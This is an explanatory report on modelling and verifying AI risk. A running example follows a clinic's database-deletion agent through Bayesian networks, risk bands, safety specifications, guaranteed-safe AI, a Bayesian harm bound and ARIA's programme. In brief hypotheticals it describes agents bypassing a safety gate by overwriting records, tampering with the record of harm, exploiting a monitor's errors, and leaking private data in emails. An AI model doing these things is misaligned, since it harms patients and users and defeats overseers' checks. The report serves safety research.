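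Jackson and colleagues propose building a Bayesian network around the limit. The analyst identifies the variables that determine whether an AI-enabled threat crosses it, including the defences, and maps how they depend on one another. The probabilities come from test results, incident reports and expert judgement. When new evidence arrives, the analyst updates the network and recalculates the probability that the threat is over the limit. A high enough probability triggers a response agreed in advance, such as a pause or an audit. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing down into measurable variables.

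Suppose the clinic sets a limit of five cases of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks. Its estimate of 6.9 is over the limit, but that figure is an average of two possibilities, because the clinic doesn't know where its backups are. There is a 90% chance that they are on a separate volume and the rate is 3.6, and a 10% chance that they share the database's volume and the rate is 36.5. The agent would have to stop if the limit applied to the average, but could continue if the clinic allowed up to a 20% chance of exceeding five, so the clinic has to specify which rule it is using.

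New evidence can change the result. Suppose the storage company reports that the backups are separate, and such reports are right nine times out of ten. The probability of a shared volume and a wrong report is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability of separate volumes and a correct report is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of a shared volume therefore falls from 10% to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%, and the average rate falls to about 4. If the company had reported a shared volume instead, the chance would have risen to 50% and the average rate to about 20.

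This approach suits decisions that someone has to repeat as evidence accumulates. Unlike the nine cyberattack models, it also includes how defenders might respond to attackers' use of AI. However, a badly calibrated network could lead to an unnecessary pause or fail to trigger a necessary one.

### Broad bands instead of precise probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues think there is too little data to estimate precise probabilities for new or very rare events. Their assessors instead place each risk in a broad band, such as one that covers a factor of ten. They rate severity from marginal to globally catastrophic, rate likelihood separately, and combine the two in a matrix with ten levels. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating, and a software tool collects the results in a report card.

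To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Each factor depends on the one before it, so the formula doesn't assume independence. For the clinic's accident, "mistake" would replace "misuse". With only three factors, though, the formula wouldn't show whether the reviewer or the backups had failed. The uncertainty also accumulates. If each factor could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, and the assessor would still have to choose a band for it.

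Suppose one band runs from 1 to 10 cases per 10,000 tasks. The clinic's rate of 6.9 falls in this band, and so does the 3.6 that would remain after moving the backups to a separate volume. A manager who saw only the bands would conclude that moving the backups makes no difference, although it would prevent almost half of the harm. Correcting the labels would reduce the rate to about 0.1 and move the clinic to a lower band. Bands are therefore better for sorting a long list of risks than for choosing between similar safeguards.

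| Method | What it assumes | What it produces | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four factors and simulation | Next year's attacks resemble past ones, and benchmark scores are informative about real attacks | A distribution of yearly harm | Where to put defences and further testing |
| Bayesian network | Analysts know the main dependences and can estimate their strength | The probability that a limit has been crossed | Whether to pause, audit or release a system |
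| Broad bands | Assessors can get within about a factor of ten | A level for each risk | Which risks need closer study |

### The charge of false precision

Nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against past cases, as insurers check flood models against records of floods, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to prevent one. A critic can therefore say that the arithmetic only makes guesses look like measurements. Cyberattacks do happen, but the data are poor because victims often keep attacks secret and attackers rarely publish their failures. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, attacks without AI will also be harder to find for comparison.

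Accidents can be too rare to test a model, even when they are well recorded. Suppose 1,000 clinics with the same set-up each run one clean-up, and nobody misses treatment. The chance of this is about 50% if the true rate is 6.9 per 10,000, and about 90% if it is 1.0 per 10,000, so this result would barely help to decide between the causal graph and the calculation that ignores the label.

One reason to estimate risk in numbers is that they are easier to prove wrong than words. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the people who built it have to review it. Almost no outcome would disprove a forecast of "significant" damage. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise enough that security companies should notice. But AI systems and defences would be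 changing at the same time, so the cause of any rise might be unclear.

The analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis, varying each input over its plausible range to see how much the result changes. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Input | Value in the clinic's model | Plausible range | Cases per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.8 to 34 |
| Agent orders the deletion under a wrong label | 90% | 50% to 100% | 3.9 to 7.7 |
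| Reviewer approves under a right label | 10% | 0% to 100% | 6.8 to 7.8 |

The clinic should report a range and not just "6.9". It also learns that its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy when the label is right hardly matters. But sensitivity analysis varies only the numbers, not the arrows, so an analyst who had left out the arrow from W to G could vary every input and never find the mistake.

Partial validation tests one part of a model at a time. For misuse, a randomised trial can compare how well novices complete a step with and without an AI system. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials in advance. The clinic can likewise test its agent on copies of its database. If the agent orders the deletion of 180 out of 200 mislabelled copies, the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. The rate of 1 in 1,000 for correctly labelled databases is much harder to confirm.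 The clinic would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that. Trials of separate parts also can't show whether the parts fail together.

Some decisions may need only a ranking of safeguards that holds across models, not an accurate estimate of total risk. In the clinic's graph, correcting all the labels prevents more harm than moving the backups as long as more than about one label in 8,000 is wrong. The ranking is therefore the same over the whole range in the table, even though the total risk varies more than fortyfold.

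A ranking can't show whether the chosen safeguard is good enough. Suppose the clinic can't correct its labels and has to rely on a separate backup volume. The backup would reduce harm to 3.6 cases per 10,000 tasks if 1% of the labels are wrong, but only to 18 if 5% are. If the limit is five cases per 10,000 tasks, the clinic would have to find out how many labels are wrong before letting the agent continue.

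## Using the structure for verification and safety cases

To prevent a bad deletion, rather than just estimate the risk at 6.9 cases per 10,000 tasks, the clinic can turn a step in the pathway into a specification, a requirement stated precisely enough for a program or a proof to check, and enforce it every time the agent acts. Both the estimate and the specification can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

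### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through this process for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and all its tools work.

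The researchers adapt STPA but derive the losses from what people value. They ask which agent behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth preventing, and write a requirement for each of those. They then turn each requirement into a specification.

| Value | Loss | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's privacy | Private information leaks | Notification emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more | An event's details, and anything derived from them, are private to people who aren't attending it, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
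| Prompt news for people attending | They hear of a change too late | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees of a change | One email to each attendee directly follows every change to an event |

A program can't check the requirements, because "essential" and "promptly" call for judgement. The specifications cover only where data may go and the order of tool calls. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its title can't go into an email to him, even if it looks harmless. Doshi and colleagues don't want to rely on a language model to screen the emails, since it might fail to flag a sensitive title.

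They propose four tiers of enforcement, which the clinic could use too.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Possible use at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private data going into an email | Deleting a database and its backups in the same task |
| Mustlist: always require | An email to each attendee after a change | A restore test before the deletion of a live database |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first notification to each attendee | Deleting a temporary database that the agent created for the same task |
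| Confirmation: ask a person | Including private information in an email | Deleting a database that someone else created |

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply these tiers, so the agent couldn't skip them. People would see only the ambiguous or high-stakes actions, which should reduce approval fatigue.

The program also needs reliable labels. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues would require labels on every tool for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether anyone has verified its outputs. A label of "unsure" could trigger a request for confirmation. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but for other tools it would need a trusted supplier or certification.

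### What the Alloy check established

The researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. They defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analysis software then tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked data without the rules, but none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

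That last result matters because a rule can prevent leaks by preventing all useful work. For example, a cautious developer might block every email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. An agent that looked for a free slot before moving a meeting could then never send the notifications the second specification requires.

The check covers only the modelled tools and sequences within the length limit, so it would miss a leak that takes more steps. It also examined a description of the system rather than running software. When the paper appeared, Doshi and colleagues still planned to build the program that intercepts real tool calls and to evaluate the approach on a wider range of real tools. They restrict the approach to agents with narrow tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent.

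### A rule for the clinic

Suppose the clinic adopts the rule that no deletion reaches a database labelled "live" unless a restore test has just passed. To make this a specification, it has to define "just", for example as within the last hour. For every deletion of a database d at time t,

label(d, t) = "live" → a restore test of d's backup passed between t − 1 hour and t

The clinic enforces this with a gate, a small program between the agent and the storage system. When the agent orders a database deleted, the gate reads the database's label. If the label isn't "live", the gate forwards the order. If it is, the gate forwards the order only if the log contains a successful restore test from the last hour.

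Assume that every deletion goes through the gate, that the log is accurate, and that the label can't change between the check and the deletion. The proof then has two cases:

- The label isn't "live". The specification requires nothing, so the deletion satisfies it.
- The label is "live". The gate has found a recent successful test, so the deletion satisfies the specification.

The gate forwards no other orders, so the rule holds whatever the agent does. Nobody has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

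But the original accident can still happen. The live database is labelled "test", so the gate forwards the order without checking for a restore test. The reviewer approves, the backup doesn't restore, and patients miss treatment. The proof is correct and the agent hasn't broken the rule, because the rule only protects databases with a certain label, and the database that holds the patients' bookings doesn't have it.

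The clinic's causal graph shows that the rule achieves little. The figures below assume that a restore test always detects a backup that won't restore.

| Rule | Cases of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 6.93 |
| Restore test before deleting a database labelled "live" | 6.88 |
| Restore test before deleting any database | 3.3 |
| Restore test before deleting any database, using a backup on a separate volume | 0 |

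The first rule prevents less than 1% of the harm, because almost all of it involves a wrong label. Extending the rule to every database removes the dependence on labels, but a backup can pass its test and then be deleted with the database if it is on the same volume (S). The last rule prevents this too. It would also slow the clean-ups, since genuine test databases may have no backups to test.

Even the zero in the last row applies only within the model. If the agent overwrites the records with a script, as in the earlier example, it never sends a deletion order for the gate to check. A better specification would be the constraint from the hazard analysis, that the clinic must always have a usable copy of its bookings. But to prove that this constraint holds, the clinic would need a model of everything that could destroy a copy.

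### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme to provide such proofs for AI systems in general. The approach combines a world model, which describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

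Verifying the clinic's gate takes no world model, because its rule only covers how the gate responds to an order. A specification such as "patients don't miss treatment" covers the outcome of an order, so the verifier needs a model of what happens in between. The clinic's causal graph and equations could serve as a small world model. If the specification were "at most five cases per 10,000 tasks", the calculation of P(H) would be the verifier, and the current system would fail because its calculated rate is 6.9 per 10,000.

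Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from an opaque simulator trained on data, to causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proven to agree with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of this scale. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

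The AI system can remain opaque. Other AI systems could search for the proofs, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People would still have to make sure that the world model and the specification are right.

### Doubts about modelling the open world

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Jackson and colleagues raise a related doubt about AI risk models, arguing that current methods can't handle the number of variables or the interactions between them. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three replies.

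Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee it supports for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of weekly clean-ups and an ε of 0.1%, that is 0.999⁵², or about 95%. But the clinic has no good way to find ε, which includes the chance of events nobody thought of.

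The second reply is that an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably only if it can predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is reasonable when the AI system is scheming against people, though people might not be able to understand or audit its world model. The reply doesn't help with the clinic's accident, which happened because the agent misjudged the database.

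Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but someone still has to check those assumptions. If the clinic's proof states that all labels are correct, the clinic is no safer until someone checks the labels.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the clinic allows for the reviewer approving anything, harm is at most 9.5 cases per 10,000 tasks. If it also allows for staff never rebuilding the bookings in time, the limit is 19. These limits don't depend on any theory of how reviewers or staff behave, but they are so high that a fairly safe system could fail to meet the specification.

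They also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong. The clinic's gate could suspend all deletions if a database labelled "test" received a real booking, which would have prevented the original accident. But shutting a system down isn't always safe. A self-driving car whose world model proves wrong in traffic needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a stop.

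### A bound on harm from many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) handles uncertainty about the world model by using many theories at once. Each theory is weighted by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its probability before any data multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Suppose the clinic's agent proposes to delete a database labelled "test", and there are three theories about the label.

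| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if the deletion goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | 0.90 | 0% |
| Staff occasionally mislabel a database | 0.08 | 1% |
| Last month's move to new storage swapped the labels | 0.02 | 50% |

The weighted average is about 1.1%. If the third theory is true, the average understates the danger more than fortyfold. The highest figure from any theory would be a safe limit, but with enough theories there will always be a far-fetched one in which the action is disastrous, so the agent could never act.

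Bengio and colleagues therefore ignore theories with very little weight. They rank the theories from heaviest to lightest and keep a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep. With α = 0.01, the clinic keeps all three theories and the limit is 50%. With α = 0.05, it drops the third and the limit is 1%.

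The choice of α determines how reliable the limit is. Let P(i*) be the true theory's probability before any data, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the limit fails. If α < δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

This works because data from the true theory are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below δ × P(i*) is at most δ. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.2, the limit is about 95% reliable with α = 0.01 and about 75% with α = 0.05.

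The result holds even if each observation depends on earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent observations from a fixed source. The analyst multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

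Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and started with a probability above zero. The clinic's list has no theory in which the agent overwrites records with a script, so if that happens, the limit can be far too low without any warning. The first version also requires an α small enough for the true theory's starting probability, which nobody knows.

The record of harm can fail too. Suppose the clinic counts missed appointments with its booking system. Two theories of harm, "patients miss treatment" and "the system records missed treatment", fit the data equally well until a deletion destroys the bookings. The system then has no appointments to count as missed, so the data favour the second theory, under which deletions are harmless. Bengio and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to treat any tampering with the record as a harm in itself, so that the AI system avoids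 the first instance.

They tested these limits in a simulated game. A program chose one of ten options on each turn, for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of options that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Middle values of α gave results similar to the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

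Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per turn. At that risk, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The clinic should therefore base its limit for a single task on the risk it can accept over a year.

Nobody can calculate the weights exactly for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, but an agent might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

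### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led it at first, and it has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to use AI in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

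The plan has changed considerably. ARIA (2025) said in a November 2025 interview that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because it expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

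ARIA has also cancelled a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical equipment, although existing projects of that kind will continue. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It is due to end in 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model can be fairly small. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, AI translates code into another programming language, and the world model covers the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can model a clinic and its patients. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, which at the clinic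 means checking the labels.

### Pathway models in a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the agent is safe enough to run the weekly clean-up", into smaller claims, with arguments and evidence for each. Writing one also involves looking for "defeaters", conditions under which an argument would fail, and a pathway model is a good source of these.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
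|---|---|---|
| Every deletion of a database labelled "live" follows a restore test | The proof about the gate | The agent deletes through a route that avoids the gate |
| The labels are correct | A check of labels against actual use | Someone mislabels a database after the check |
| Staff can restore whatever the agent deletes | A restore drill | The deletion also erases the backups (S) |

The model's scenarios and estimates can also be evidence, for example that the clinic has identified and estimated all the main hazards. But Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace the model. People writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that would make a credible argument, so they don't need to map every route to harm. They also often replace a claim they can't test with one they can. For example, "the agent will never delete live bookings" might become "the agent deleted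 none in 3,000 trials", which doesn't cover situations outside the trials.

Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead, which is closer to building scenarios.

A pathway model can't replace the safety case either. It can produce an estimate of 6.9 cases per 10,000 tasks, but someone still has to argue that this rate is acceptable and that the model describes the system in use. A safety case can also include evidence that doesn't correspond to any sequence of events, such as compliance with a technical standard.

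A safety case also needs more certainty than a risk model. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, 95% confidence in each gives only about 60% confidence that all ten are true. A risk model with inputs that uncertain can still help the clinic choose between safeguards.

### Fixed requirements in five other industries

Touzet and colleagues examined risk management in five industries and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilistic assessment. A system either meets a fixed requirement or it doesn't, however unlikely the event in question.

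| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Probabilistic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor withstands specified accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break, under worst-case assumptions | Frequency of core damage across thousands of scenarios |
| Aviation | The aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of each hazard's likelihood and severity |
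| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known vulnerabilities, mostly without regard to likelihood | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | The bank withstands a specified severe recession or market fall | The loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days |
| Submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the vessel can recover from flooding | Selective use, as for fires in new lithium-ion batteries |

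Industries vary widely in how they balance guarantees and probabilities. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Finance relies mainly on probabilities and uses stress tests as a backstop. Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well, because a severity score doesn't guarantee anything. The comparison shows that combining the two is common, but not how much the combination contributed to each industry's safety record.

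Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both approaches, and that for the most severe risks the probability of harm must be zero. They acknowledge that nobody can currently guarantee this, because nobody can list every accident that a general-purpose AI model might cause or safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for more research on AI systems that can be proven safe.

The clinic can already set a fixed requirement of this kind, because the requirement can apply to its storage instead of the AI model. For example, it could require staff to be able to restore the bookings within four hours if any one database is deleted, and test this with a drill on a copy of the whole system. Like the engine-failure rule for aircraft, this requirement would apply no matter how rarely the agent makes a mistake, and it wouldn't depend on the labels.
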